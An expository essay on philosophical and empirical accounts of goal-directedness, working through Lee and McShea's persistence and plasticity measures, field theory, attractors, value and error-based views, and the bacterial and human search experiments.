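R can differ from 0.5 because walls and rules of movement change which moves are possible. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a six-by-six grid of points, on which an entity can move only along the lines to a neighbouring point. They calculate R at four points, A to D. The coordinates below are one arrangement that gives their values. The goal is at (3, 3), and columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 6.

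| Point | Position | Possible moves | Good moves | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3), in line with the goal | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (6, 6), in a corner | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (1, 3), on an edge | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | (5, 5), diagonal to the goal | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

No wall restricts the entity at A, but the rules forbid diagonal moves, and three of its four possible moves take it further away. At D, two of the four moves bring it closer. If an entity makes good moves half the time, its P is therefore 0 at D, 0.25 at C and 0.33 at A. The same share of good moves is better evidence of persistence at A, where an entity moving at random would make fewer good moves.

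At B the entity can only get closer to the goal. G/N and R are both 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and P is undefined. This is the right result, since a perfectly directed entity and a random one would both leave the corner with a good move, and watching them do so could not tell them apart. (If the goal lay on one of the two edges that meet at the corner, only one of the moves would be good and R would be 0.5.)

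To calculate P for several points together, Lee and McShea average R over the moves that the entity made. With one move at each of the four points, the average is (0.25 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.52. They also group points by distance. A and C are both two steps from the goal, so with one move at each, R for that distance is 0.29. If the entity then makes four more moves at C, C accounts for five of the six moves, and the average becomes (0.25 + 5 × 0.33) / 6, or about 0.32.

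Including the corner in such an average does not distort P. The move from B adds one to both the number of good moves and the number expected by chance. These cancel, so the combined P depends only on moves that could have been good or bad.

### Uniform regions and competing influences

Averaging is misleading when the entity behaves differently in different places. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person in a large field trying to find a pizza by smell, but unable to smell it from more than 10 metres away. To add some numbers, suppose he makes 80 good moves out of 100 within that range and 150 out of 300 outside it. With R at 0.5 throughout, P is 0.6 near the pizza and 0 further away. Combining all 400 moves gives a P of 0.15, which doesn't describe his behaviour in either area.

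Lee and McShea therefore divide the space into regions where conditions are roughly uniform and calculate a separate P for each. In the field, these would be ring-shaped bands around the pizza. In a petri dish, the observer would separate the bacteria near the rim from the others, because a bacterium at the rim can hardly avoid moving inward, whether or not it senses the food in the middle. The observer needs to allow only for conditions that affect movement. If dye in the water doesn't affect the bacteria, the observer needn't divide a tube whose colour varies along its length.

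Other influences can pull an entity toward or away from the goal. Suppose a magnetic field in the dish draws bacteria away from the food, so that only 40 per cent of moves would be good without the food's attraction. If 55 per cent of the moves are good when the food is present, P is (0.55 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 0.25. Using an R of 0.5 would give a P of 0.1 and make the bacteria look much less persistent than they are. Lee and McShea don't calculate R for forces like this, but they see no difficulty in principle. An experimenter could estimate it by removing the food and counting the moves that would have been good.

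The observer's question determines which influences to correct for. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, an observer studying its search for food must correct for the effect of the light, and vice versa. P therefore always measures persistence toward a goal the observer has already chosen. If the light and the food are on the same side of the dish, the same moves bring the bacterium closer to both, and counting those moves does not reveal which one it is pursuing.

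### Plasticity and starting distance

Nagel's test for plasticity was whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea point out that almost anything passes this test on a line or a flat surface. Even an entity that wanders at random will eventually reach the goal from any starting point, unless walls or repelling forces prevent it. They instead measure how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance from the goal increases.

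An entity that goes straight to its goal travels 10 centimetres from a starting distance of 10 and 20 centimetres from a distance of 20. If one plots path length against starting distance, its results lie on a line with a slope of 1. An entity that travels 15 and 30 centimetres from those distances has a slope of 1.5. Lee and McShea call the slope S and define plasticity as:

Q = 1 / S

The straight-line mover has a Q of 1, and the entity with a slope of 1.5 has a Q of 0.67. The more an entity's paths lengthen with distance, the closer Q comes to zero.

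P compares an entity with a random one, but Q compares it with a perfect one. Lee and McShea chose this because the paths of random walkers vary too much to show a stable relationship between starting distance and path length. On an open line, the average length never settles down, however many runs one observes. The median does, but it grows roughly with the square of the starting distance, so the slope would depend on which distances the observer used. A random walker therefore provides no fixed slope for comparison, whereas a straight-line mover always has a slope of 1.

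The observer groups the paths by starting distance, finds the median path length in each group, and fits a straight line from zero through the medians. Lee and McShea use medians because a path can't be shorter than the starting distance but can be almost any amount longer, so one very long path could greatly raise the mean.

Making the line start from zero can change Q considerably. Suppose a beetle always walks 10 centimetres in a circle before going straight to its food. From 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away, it travels 20, 30 and 40. Each extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre to the path, so an ordinary line of best fit has a slope of 1 and Q is 1. The line from zero has a slope of 1.43 and gives a Q of 0.7. Lee and McShea describe plasticity as the effect of increasing the starting distance, which fits the first result better. Starting the line from zero makes Q closer to a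 measure of the paths' average directness, so a fixed detour at the start lowers it.

Q also has no correction like R for the structure of the space. Suppose the goal is three columns and four rows away on a grid. The straight-line distance is 5, but an entity that can move only along the grid lines needs at least 7 steps. If the observer measures starting distance in a straight line and path length in steps, even a perfect entity that always starts in that direction has a slope of 1.4 and a Q of 0.71. Lee and McShea acknowledge that a better measure would allow for such restrictions, but leave the correction for later work.

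### A worked example

Suppose a beetle lives on a long straight wire with a drop of honey at one point. It moves one centimetre at a time and stops when it reaches the honey. The smell affects it equally everywhere, so the whole wire counts as one region. Nothing blocks its way, so R is 0.5. An observer releases it three times from each of three distances and records these paths.

| Starting distance (cm) | Path lengths (cm) | Median length (cm) | Good moves | All moves |
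|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4, 10 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 14 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 6 | 8, 10, 22 | 10 | 29 | 40 |

The starting distance and the distance travelled determine the number of good moves. For example, a beetle that starts 2 centimetres from the honey and travels 4 centimetres to reach it, in 1-centimetre moves, must make three moves toward the honey and one away from it.

In total, 58 of the 80 moves are good, so G/N is 0.725 and P is 2 × 0.725 − 1, or 0.45.

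For Q, the observer needs the slope of the best line from zero through the three medians. To find it, one multiplies each distance by its median length, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the squared distances:

S = (2 × 4 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 10) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 92 / 56 = 1.64

Q is therefore 1 / 1.64, or 0.61. A beetle that always went straight to the honey would have scored 1 on both measures.

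In this example, P is lower than Q largely because of the longest path from each distance. Those three paths contain 17 of the 22 bad moves, which lowers P. They don't affect the medians, so Q would be the same if each were ten times longer.

### What changed from Nagel's definitions

Nagel's persistence involves a disturbance and a response to it. Tugby's version defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. Lee and McShea also begin with disturbances, but they argue that a disturbance's nature, and even its effect, does not matter. Once the whales have diverted the torpedo, it is at a new place, and one can count how often it moves toward the ship from there. Persistence then becomes the tendency to move toward the goal from any point, so an observer can calculate P without seeing a disturbance.

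This makes little difference for a bacterium, because currents constantly knock it off course and it often turns at random, so almost every move follows a disturbance. It matters more for a wind-up toy car with fixed wheels that someone points at a lamp across a smooth floor. Every move is good, so P is 1. But if someone gives the car a quarter turn, every later move takes it further from the lamp. The car isn't persistent in Nagel's sense, yet an observer who watched only undisturbed runs would still give it a P of 1. Disturbing the entity and counting only the moves that follow would fix this, and it fits Lee and McShea's initial definition, although their formula doesn't require it.

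The change also has the advantage that P can be high even when a system fails to reach its goal. A torpedo that runs out of fuel halfway to the ship can still have a P close to 1. Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories because they make no provision for such failures. P is less suited to the machine that chases a light in ever-growing arcs, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow considered purposeful. That machine spends about half its time moving away from the light, so its P is about zero.

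Q differs more from Nagel's plasticity, which covered alternative paths as well as different starting positions. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell had already separated these abilities in a 1945 book. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), an abridged chapter from that book, distinguishes reaching a goal in different ways from reaching it from different starting positions. Q concerns only the starting positions, and only their distance from the goal.

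Suppose one rat knows three equally long corridors to its food, while another knows only one of them. Their paths have the same length, so their Q is the same. If someone blocks the corridor they share, the first rat still reaches its food by another, but the second never does. This failure does not lower the second rat's Q, because the calculation includes only completed paths. If the first rat's other corridors were longer, using them would even reduce its Q below the second rat's. Yet the first rat is clearly more plastic by Nagel's definition.

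Alternative routes still matter in other accounts. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require behaviour to compensate for disturbances or use alternative strategies in relation to the goal. They also require a suitable ending, such as recognising success and moving on to something else, or giving up coherently. Neither P nor Q measures how the behaviour ends. In Lee and McShea's model of movement on a line, the entity stops at the goal because the model makes it stop.

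Q is therefore closer to a measure of efficiency than of flexibility. Lee and McShea acknowledge that biologists already use similar measures, such as the "straightness index" and "navigation efficiency", which are usually calculated by dividing the direct distance between a path's ends by its total length. They call their measure plasticity for consistency with the philosophical literature, but the name can mislead, because a high Q is no evidence that an entity could find another way if its usual route were closed.

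### No threshold for having a goal

Lee and McShea state that P and Q cannot by themselves define or identify a goal-directed system, and they set no threshold for having a goal. A bacterium with a P of 0.05 is still goal-directed. The toy car would score 1 on both measures if someone aimed it at the lamp from several distances, but that would not make it goal-directed. The car is not among the systems Lee and McShea proposed to measure, because few people would say it has a goal.

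Lee and McShea leave open the possibility that a certain level of persistence, or some combination of persistence and plasticity, might later prove necessary and sufficient for having a goal. Scores from undisturbed runs can't provide such a threshold, because no score could be higher than the toy car's. A more plausible threshold would have to use how an entity moves after someone pushes it off course.

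## Three other views: a guiding field, attractors, and value

Lee and McShea's measures don't explain why a system behaves persistently and plastically. McShea has a separate theory that a larger structure outside the system guides it. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that having a goal means converging on a certain state despite disturbance. Bedau argued in 1992 that a system has no goal if its behaviour benefits nothing. McShea accepts that the marble in the bowl has a goal, though only barely. Heylighen rules it out because it doesn't run on a continuing supply of energy, and Bedau because nothing benefits when it comes to rest.

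### A field around the bacterium

McShea set out his theory in 2012 and later developed it with Gunnar Babcock under the name "field theory". A field, in their sense, is a large physical structure that affects smaller things anywhere inside it. Examples include the sugar gradient in a petri dish, the earth's magnetism and the sound around a ship. A field can have gaps, like a line of buoys leading into a harbour, but it has to change slowly compared with the thing it guides.

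Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, describe how this works for a bacterium. The bacterium swims in a straight run, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It prolongs a run when it detects that the sugar concentration is rising, though it cannot steer toward the sugar. Suppose that runs toward the sugar last three seconds and runs away from it last one. Even if the bacterium sets off equally often in both directions, each pair of runs brings it closer to the sugar by two seconds' swimming.

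Persistence and plasticity then follow from the size of the field, because the gradient is present wherever a current carries the bacterium and wherever it starts. Nothing inside the bacterium records where the sugar is, and without the gradient the same machinery would make it wander aimlessly. Babcock and McShea therefore hold that guidance always comes from outside the thing it guides. They contrast this guidance with a sideways influence from something of similar size, such as a grain of sand that knocks the bacterium off course.

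McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, presents this as an empirical claim about how all known goal-directed systems work, not as a definition. He grants that an engineer could build a car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance and no outside signals, but says the slightest error would ruin the journey. Inertial guidance looks like a harder case for him. A ballistic missile can measure its own accelerations, work out how far a gust has pushed it, and correct its course without any signal from the target or from satellites. McShea could reply that the missile's errors build up, so over a long enough journey it would need an outside reference. That is true, but the missile is still persistent until then.

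One could also object that the field doesn't fix the goal. McShea points out that a neon sign draws a moth to the light and a driver to the restaurant, while a coyote keeps away from both. The sign is the same, so the difference must lie in the animals. The field supplies information about where things are, and the entity's own workings determine which place it seeks. McShea accepts that internal mechanisms are essential, and he says he agrees with the feedback account about how a torpedo works. He complains that talk of sensors and controllers draws attention away from the sound that fills the water.

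### Why evolution would have goals

McShea thinks evolution can be goal-directed, although biology teachers commonly warn students that it is not. In his view, a lineage under natural selection has the same structure as the bacterium in its gradient, with the lineage as the small entity and the ecology around it as the field. He agrees that no mind or inner force steers evolution and that no outcome is inevitable.

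McShea's main example is the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar. More than 130,000 years ago it colonised Aldabra, an island in the Seychelles that probably had no predators, and evolved into a flightless form. The sea later covered the island, and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species colonised it again and became flightless a second time. McShea takes the repetition as plasticity, and he infers persistence from the random variation that must have threatened to carry the lineage away from flightlessness.

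The example is weaker than it looks. Both colonisations began with the same flying species, so they are stronger evidence that the result is repeatable than that it can come from different starting points. Also, nobody observed the lineage stray and return. McShea's wider point about convergence, in which different lineages independently evolve the same trait, is better evidence of plasticity.

McShea also allows fields other than selection. In the virus that causes COVID-19, copying errors replace C, one of the four chemical letters of the genetic code, with U, another of the four, more often than chance would predict. The share of U rises until the errors harm the virus and selection stops the increase. If the share fell below that level, the bias would raise it again. McShea counts this as goal-directed because a physical process drives it, even though the extra U's do not seem to help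 the virus.

McShea also counts some trends that depend on a boundary as goal-directed. Suppose that the first birds were about as small as a bird can be. Later species could be larger but not smaller, so the average size would rise even if being large brought no advantage. He counts this trend as goal-directed if the lower limit is physical, for instance because smaller bodies could not survive. A rise in the number of cell types from a minimum of one would not count, because it is logically impossible for an organism to have fewer than one. A run of increases that happened by chance would not count either.

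The body-size case is hard to reconcile with the measure of persistence McShea devised with Lee, which subtracts the effect of a boundary as part of what chance would produce. Well above the lower size limit, a bird lineage grows as often as it shrinks. At the limit it can only grow, but the same is true of a lineage that changes at random, so its persistence toward larger size would be zero. McShea could reply that the observer decides which influences to subtract, and that someone interested in the limit should leave its effect in. But then a ball bouncing at random in a closed room would count as persistent whenever it hit a wall.

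A different criticism is that "an ecological field moved the lineage" only restates the claim that natural selection moved it. McShea accepts this, but he wants the restatement to show what selection has in common with a bacterium's search for food.

### A ball with one level and a brain with many

For McShea, the ball in the bowl has a goal to a very small degree, with gravity as the field and the ball as the entity. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) suggests measuring the degree by the system's structure, counting how many levels of fields and entities are nested and how many such hierarchies run side by side. The ball has one level and nothing relevant inside it. A dung beetle that rolls its dung in a straight line takes its bearings from the Milky Way, but it also contains nested systems for movement, smell, growth and repair.

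This gives them an answer to Bedau's argument that no amount of added complexity turns a pendulum into a goal-directed system. If the pendulum already has a goal to some degree, there is no transition to explain. But the proposed scale counts nested levels, and a sick beetle that rolls its dung in circles has as many of these as a healthy one. The count therefore measures how elaborate a creature is, and may be a poor measure of how strongly it is directed at a particular goal.

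Babcock and McShea also require some freedom, meaning the capacity to move independently of the field. A ball in a funnel can bounce off irregularities in the surface and still reach the bottom. In a tube barely wider than the ball, it has almost no room to deviate, and they think it is no longer goal-directed. The bead on a straight wire, which is plastic under Nagel's wording, would presumably fail this requirement for the same reason.

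Human intentions are the hardest case for a theory of external guidance, since a wish to post a letter is inside the person who has it. McShea and Babcock reply that "external" only makes sense relative to a level. The chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo, for example, are outside the cells but inside the embryo. They suggest that a desire may similarly be a pattern of brain activity that is larger than the systems for thinking and movement and physically surrounds them. If a neighbour stops someone on the way to the post office, the desire remains and directs the person back to the errand. McShea and Babcock call this idea speculative and admit that nothing in neurobiology yet supports it, although they know of nothing that contradicts it.

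The objection McShea takes most seriously is that his theory counts too many things as goal-directed. If a ball qualifies, the theory may leave out whatever made purpose puzzling to Aristotle and Kant. McShea concedes this, but thinks there may be less to purpose than people suppose. Anyone who disagrees can still put the ball at the bottom of the scale and treat agency as a special arrangement of fields within fields. This position is consistent, but it abandons the equilibrium problem by drawing no line between the marble and the torpedo.

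### Convergence on an attractor

Heylighen's account uses attractors and needs no surrounding field. An attractor is a state or set of states toward which a system moves from all nearby states, and these nearby states form the attractor's basin. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), Heylighen proposes that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the basin. McShea says the main difference from field theory is that Heylighen describes the geometry of the space in which a system moves, whereas that theory identifies the physical cause of the movement.

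A simple equation, not Heylighen's own, illustrates why the two signs follow. Let x be the state of a system, and let it change at the rate:

dx/dt = x − x³

The rate is zero when x is 1. It is positive between 0 and 1, so x rises, and negative above 1, so x falls. Every positive starting value, such as 0.2 or 3, therefore leads to 1, which is plasticity. If something pushes the system from 1 down to 0.3, it returns to 1, which is persistence. But a push to −0.1 takes it out of the basin, and it moves to a second attractor at −1. The account thus explains why persistence holds only within limits, and it defines the limit exactly as the edge of the basin.

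It also applies to goals that aren't places, since x could be a temperature or the amount of water in the blood. But the same equation describes a marble in a trough with two dips, if thick oil in the trough keeps the marble from overshooting. Without some restriction, every equilibrium system would again have a goal.

Heylighen therefore restricts goal-directedness to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. At equilibrium, no differences in energy remain to drive change. A ball at rest in a bowl can stay there indefinitely without fuel, but a bacterium dies if it stops taking in energy. Heylighen's reason for the restriction, as Cool and colleagues quote it, is that the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness".

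The restriction handles the weight and spring better than Nagel's independence condition did, because neither part draws on a continuing supply of energy. It still includes the torpedo, the kidney and the steam engine with its governor. It does less well with a candle flame, which burns fuel continuously and regains its shape after a puff of air. McShea reports that Heylighen also requires some autonomy or agency, which might exclude the flame. If so, the account would depend heavily on that requirement, and agency is about as hard to define as having a goal.

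### Creatures on a grid

Cool and colleagues question the restriction using Lenia, a system that has no energy. Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together under one rule. Each cell can have any value from 0 to 1. At each step, the value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the values around it. With some rules and starting patterns, a compact shape forms and glides across the grid, keeping its form. Researchers call these shapes creatures.

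The study tested four of these creatures in ten environments that contained hidden regions. When some of a cell's neighbours were hidden, the program left them out of the average and gave the visible ones proportionally more weight. If hidden cells account for 40 per cent of the weight and the visible ones add up to 0.12, for example, the cell acts on 0.12 / 0.6, or 0.2. Hidden regions therefore don't block a creature, but they distort the information its shape depends on, and enough distortion destroys it.

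Each creature started at the centre of each environment, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and ran for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to; the fourth, S1s, died instead. O2u began to curve away as soon as its cells' neighbourhoods overlapped a hidden region, and it turned more sharply as it got closer. K6s often slid along the edges. K4s did this too, but in some head-on encounters it collapsed into a different, pulsating shape and then re-formed, travelling the other way.

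To find out why, Cool and colleagues hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of each creature's body in turn. A patch on the right side generally made the creature turn left, and vice versa. The points that produced the largest turns lay next to points where a patch killed the creature or permanently changed its form. Large turns happened only when the creature's shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover, but many such recoveries produced little turning. In O2u, sensitive points at the front give the creature a chance to turn before a hidden region reaches the lethal points, whereas most of the front of S1s is lethal.

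Cool and colleagues judged recovery by sorting the values of a creature's active cells from highest to lowest and comparing the list with that of an undisturbed creature. This ignores where the cells are, so two differently arranged shapes could in principle get the same score. They report, however, that the method reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

Cool and colleagues explain this in Heylighen's terms. The attractor is the creature's shape, whatever its position or heading. After a disturbance the shape returns, but the creature may travel in a new direction because it is equally stable whichever way it faces. Different starting states lead to the same shape but not to the same heading, which they call "partial equifinality". If the creature has a goal, it is perhaps to keep its form, and the turning is a by-product of recovery. They add that this general picture does not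 guarantee a turn away from the hidden region, since a creature with different dynamics might have turned toward it.

They object that Heylighen's restriction excludes these creatures, however rich their behaviour, because Lenia has no obvious quantity corresponding to energy. They would prefer a continuous scale based on the structure of a system's attractors, with the ball in a bowl at one end. The electricity used by the computer running Lenia doesn't make the creatures qualify, since a computer simulating a marble uses electricity too.

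Heylighen could answer that the creatures have no goals. The objection assumes that they behave enough like goal-directed systems to count, which is the point in dispute. The study gives some reason to assume this, because the creatures recover from disturbances and most avoid what would destroy them. But it covers four creatures and one kind of disturbance, and it does not yet provide a way to predict from a set of rules whether a creature will turn away. It also does not work out the scale that would replace the restriction. It does show that avoidance can arise without fuel, design or evolution, so a theory that requires energy has to explain why energy matters to having a goal, beyond the fact that requiring it rules out the marble.

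### What the settling is good for

Bedau rejected both Nagel's independence condition and Van Gulick's alternative to it, and concluded that philosophers had been looking for the wrong kind of property. He proposed that an equilibrium system lacks a goal when its settling is of no value to anything. A marble coming to rest in a bowl need not benefit anyone, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

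To test this, he imagines an animal with a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The animal keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom, so the organ gives it a sense of balance, which benefits it. Bedau thinks the organ clearly has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. He makes the same claim about a marble and bowl that someone uses to find out how steady a surface is. The laws governing the marble are the same as before, and only the benefit seems to be new.

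A critic could reply that the animal or person is also new, and that the complexity of this larger system makes the difference. Bedau answers that a marble-like system could also be part of a complicated solar system with many planets, moons and comets, and neither the part nor the whole would have a goal. This shows that being part of something complicated isn't enough. It doesn't show that value makes the difference, because the balance organ adds feedback as well as benefit. It affects how the animal corrects its posture, and no moon does anything like that.

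A case with a benefit but no feedback would separate them. Suppose a pebble rolls into a dip and comes to rest over a crack, which happens to stop a pool from draining, so the tadpoles in it survive. The tadpoles benefit, but few people would say that the pebble had the goal of saving them. This doesn't refute Bedau, who claims only that an appropriate role for value is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, but he still needs to say which benefits count.

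Bedau is clearer about what a benefit is. Something is good for a plant only if it promotes interests that are the plant's own and don't depend on what anyone else values. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant wants nothing. More water keeps the vortex in a draining bath going but isn't good for it, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and vortices do not would take a theory of value, which he doesn't provide.

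Many scientists would object that nature contains no values, so it could not contain goals that depend on value. Bedau replies that his account concerns what makes a living thing healthier or worse off, which biologists can investigate without deciding what is just or right. He adds that his proposal only links goals to value, so someone who thinks that observers project value onto the world can say the same about goals. That reply is sound, but a follower of Bedau who took that view of value would also have to accept that undiscovered organisms have no goals, which Bedau had counted against the idea that goals depend on human interest.

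The value view works well for the patient whose blood settles at 80 per cent water. The attractor is at 80, but 90 is better for the patient, so a doctor can say that the body is failing. The view works less well for the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined, which attacks innocent people against its maker's wishes. It may pursue them as persistently as any missile but benefit nobody. Bedau could appeal to the benefit such weapons usually bring their users, but that is a benefit of the type of weapon, and a particular weapon may not provide it.

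### Behaviour that can go wrong

A doctor's judgement that the patient's body is failing implies a standard that the body can fall short of. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, build their account on such standards. They argue that goal-directed action in living things can be right or wrong. An action can go wrong by coming too early or too late, being too strong or too weak, or responding to the wrong thing. They regard persistence and plasticity as a behaviourist description that leaves out these standards.

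Their leading example is blood clotting. A clot must form after an injury, and only then, because a clot in the wrong place can block an artery. But platelets, the small cells that start the process, cannot detect the injury itself. A damaged vessel exposes a protein called collagen, and the platelets respond to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning a physical sign that stands in for the thing the action concerns.

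Relying on markers makes mistakes possible. Fatty deposits in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no injury, and the platelets then form a clot that may cause a heart attack. Other organisms exploit the same weakness. The Venus flytrap, for example, attracts flies with a food-like odour.

Markers also explain when an action stops, which neither of Nagel's signs covers. The purpose of eating is to supply the body's tissues with nutrients, which commonly take several hours to arrive. An animal that kept eating until then would overeat badly, so it stops partly because its stomach has stretched. Barandiaran and Rama set a similar standard by requiring a suitable ending. An animal that keeps searching after finding what it was looking for has made an error, even if its path to the object was perfect.

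On this approach, the marble has no goal because it cannot make a mistake. It responds to the slope itself, not to a sign of it. If someone reshapes the bowl to move its lowest point, the marble rolls to the new one, and it would be odd to say it had been fooled. The torpedo that follows a pod of whales, by contrast, has mistaken their sound for a ship's.

The weakness of the account is that a mistake presupposes a goal. Hill and colleagues define a marker partly as a sign of something toward which an organism's behaviour is already goal-directed, so using markers to define goal-directedness would be circular. The circularity may be harmless for their purpose, which is to describe the phenomenon before anyone explains it. They base the standard for mistakes on survival, since animals have to eat, avoid predators and stop bleeding. This gives a kidney or a platelet a standard of its own, but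 a torpedo does not need to survive. Its error with the whales is an error only by the standard of the people who launched it, and Nagel wanted an account that did not depend on anyone's intentions.

### Different experiments on the same bacterium

These disagreements affect what an experimenter would look for. A field theorist would move the sugar gradient without disturbing the bacterium. If the bacterium changed course to match, the gradient was guiding it. If it kept returning to the old place with nothing there to guide it, that would be evidence against the theory.

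Someone who held Heylighen's view would move the bacterium various distances in many directions to find out how far it could be displaced and still return. They would also check that its convergence depended on a supply of energy, since a starved bacterium eventually stops swimming, while a marble needs only a slope to roll down.

Bedau would ask how the bacterium benefits from reaching the sugar. An experimenter could compare how well bacteria grow with and without it. If they gathered just as reliably around a dye that did not benefit them, they would have an attractor but, on the face of it, no goal.

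For Hill and colleagues, if the dye triggered the same receptor as sugar, the bacteria would be responding to a marker without the thing it normally indicates. Their arrival at the dye would be a mistake of the kind that goal-directed behaviour makes possible. Bedau could agree if he considered what the response usually brings the bacteria rather than what it brought them this time. The bacteria might take identical paths toward the dye and the sugar, so an observer who recorded only movement could not tell a successful search from a mistaken one.

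## What the measures gave for a bacterium and a human, and what else they fit

In their first demonstration, Lee and McShea measured the persistence and plasticity of *Escherichia coli* bacteria swimming toward MeAsp, which they can sense but can't digest. MeAsp, a chemical relative of the amino acid aspartate, is a real counterpart of the imaginary dye that attracts bacteria without feeding them. The recordings came from *Drift and behavior of E. coli cells* (Micali, Colin and colleagues, 2017), which studied how a bacterium's progress up a gradient depends on the concentration around it.

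### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long, thin filaments called flagella. *Chemotactic drift speed for bacterial motility pattern with two alternating turning events* explains that when all the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a nearly straight path, called a run. When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell changes direction, which is called a tumble. Runs last about a second when the cells are far apart, according to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Collective Motion of Escherichia coli at High Cell Density* (2019).

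When the cell's receptors are active, they start a chain of reactions that makes the flagella more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. MeAsp binds to the receptors and makes them less active, so a cell swimming toward higher concentrations runs for longer before it tumbles. Over the next 10 to 20 seconds, enzymes attach small chemical groups to the receptors and return their activity to its usual level. The cell therefore responds when the concentration rises, but the response fades if the concentration stays high.

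Progress is slow because each tumble leaves the cell facing in a largely random direction, so many runs start the wrong way. A steeper gradient speeds progress only up to a limit. In simulations by Micali and colleagues, the cells swam at 11.8 micrometres per second, but their progress up the gradient never exceeded about 3.3. In a very steep gradient, the receptors shut down completely and the cell stops tumbling. Small random rotations then turn it off course, and it cannot correct its direction until it starts tumbling again.

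### Persistence in the channel

Micali and colleagues joined two reservoirs by a channel about 2 millimetres long. Only one reservoir contained MeAsp, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. They filmed bacteria in the middle of the channel three times on each of three days.

Lee and McShea used only each bacterium's position along the gradient. They numbered the positions from x = 0, at the highest concentration in view, to x = 1,022, at the lowest, so a good move reduced x. They discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, recorded a move every half second, and divided the view into ten bands of 100 units and one of 22. They took R to be 0.5 everywhere because the edges of the view weren't walls.

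Between x = 100 and x = 1,000, P was between 0.03 and 0.05 in every band. Across these bands, 121,824 of the 234,228 moves (52 per cent) were good, which gives a P of 0.04. A bacterium makes 120 half-second moves in a minute, so on average about 62 would be good and 58 bad.

This tendency is weak, but it isn't due to chance. If the roughly 26,000 moves in a band were independent, P would have a standard error of about 0.006. The true error is somewhat larger because successive moves often belong to the same run, but 0.04 is still well above zero. The nine middle bands differ from one another no more than expected by chance.

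The value is also low partly because positions were recorded every half second. If they were recorded only every 4.5 seconds, P would be about 0.1, assuming the half-second moves were independent and equally long.

The bands at the two ends gave odd results. P was −0.01 between x = 0 and x = 100, where there was most MeAsp, and 0.16 between x = 1,000 and x = 1,022, where there was least. Lee and McShea think the edges of the camera's view probably caused this. A bacterium that makes good moves near x = 0 soon swims out of view, and its track may be too short to keep. The same thing happens near x = 1,022 to bacteria that make bad moves. The remaining tracks therefore contain too few good moves near x = 0 and too many near x = 1,022.

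The figures fit this explanation. The last band is so narrow that most of it lies close to the edge, which makes its P look more extreme. Merging it with the neighbouring band, which makes it about as wide as the first band, gives a P of 0.07. This is 0.03 above the value for the middle of the channel, while the first band is 0.05 below it, so the two distortions are similar in size and opposite in direction.

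A recording without MeAsp would be a more direct test, because the same distortions should appear in it. Other researchers have made such recordings. For example, *Enhanced bacterial chemotaxis in confined microchannels* compares 3,206 tracks in a gradient with 4,755 tracks without one. An observer could use the tracks without a gradient to measure R in each band instead of assuming it is 0.5.

### Plasticity and the two goal lines

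The bacteria had no reason to stop anywhere in view, so Lee and McShea drew an imaginary goal line at x = 300. They used tracks that started between x = 300 and x = 400, lasted at least two seconds and reached the line. This selection favours short paths. They grouped the tracks by starting distance in steps of 10 units and found a slope of 1.40 and a Q of 0.714. With the goal line at x = 100, the slope was 1.99 and Q was 0.502.

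Lee and McShea cite the difference in Q as evidence that a bacterium's plasticity varies with the concentration of the attractant. Each slope had a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone, but something other than concentration probably caused most of it. On the first day, the concentration rose from 43 to 60 per cent of the reservoir's over the whole width of the view. If it rose evenly, it was only about 6 per cent higher at x = 100 than at x = 300. In the model used by Micali and colleagues, the receptor that matters at these concentrations is sensitive over a roughly thirtyfold range. P was also nearly the same in the bands just before the two lines, at 0.033 and 0.029.

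### A finger on a warm plate

In the second demonstration, one person searched by touch for a hidden heat source. Lee and McShea drew a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart, on a metal plate and put the source at a random place underneath. The subject, who could see the plate, started each search with one finger at the centre and moved along the grid lines from point to point until he reached the source. After each search, they let the plate cool and moved the source. The subject completed 40 searches and made 917 moves that they could score.

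On average, he first felt the heat 3.9 units from the source, or about 10 centimetres away. Lee and McShea calculated P separately for each unit of distance. Combining their sixteen bands into three gives these results:

| Distance from the source (units) | Moves | Good moves | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 410 | 67% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 4 to 12 | 469 | 57% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 12 to 17 | 38 | 63% | 0.51 | 0.25 |

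P was more than twice as high within four units as between four and twelve. This is the most convincing result in either demonstration, because P rose where the subject had some heat to follow. The figure for the longest distances means little because it combines small groups of moves, including one of ten with a P of −0.24 and one of only two with a P of 1.

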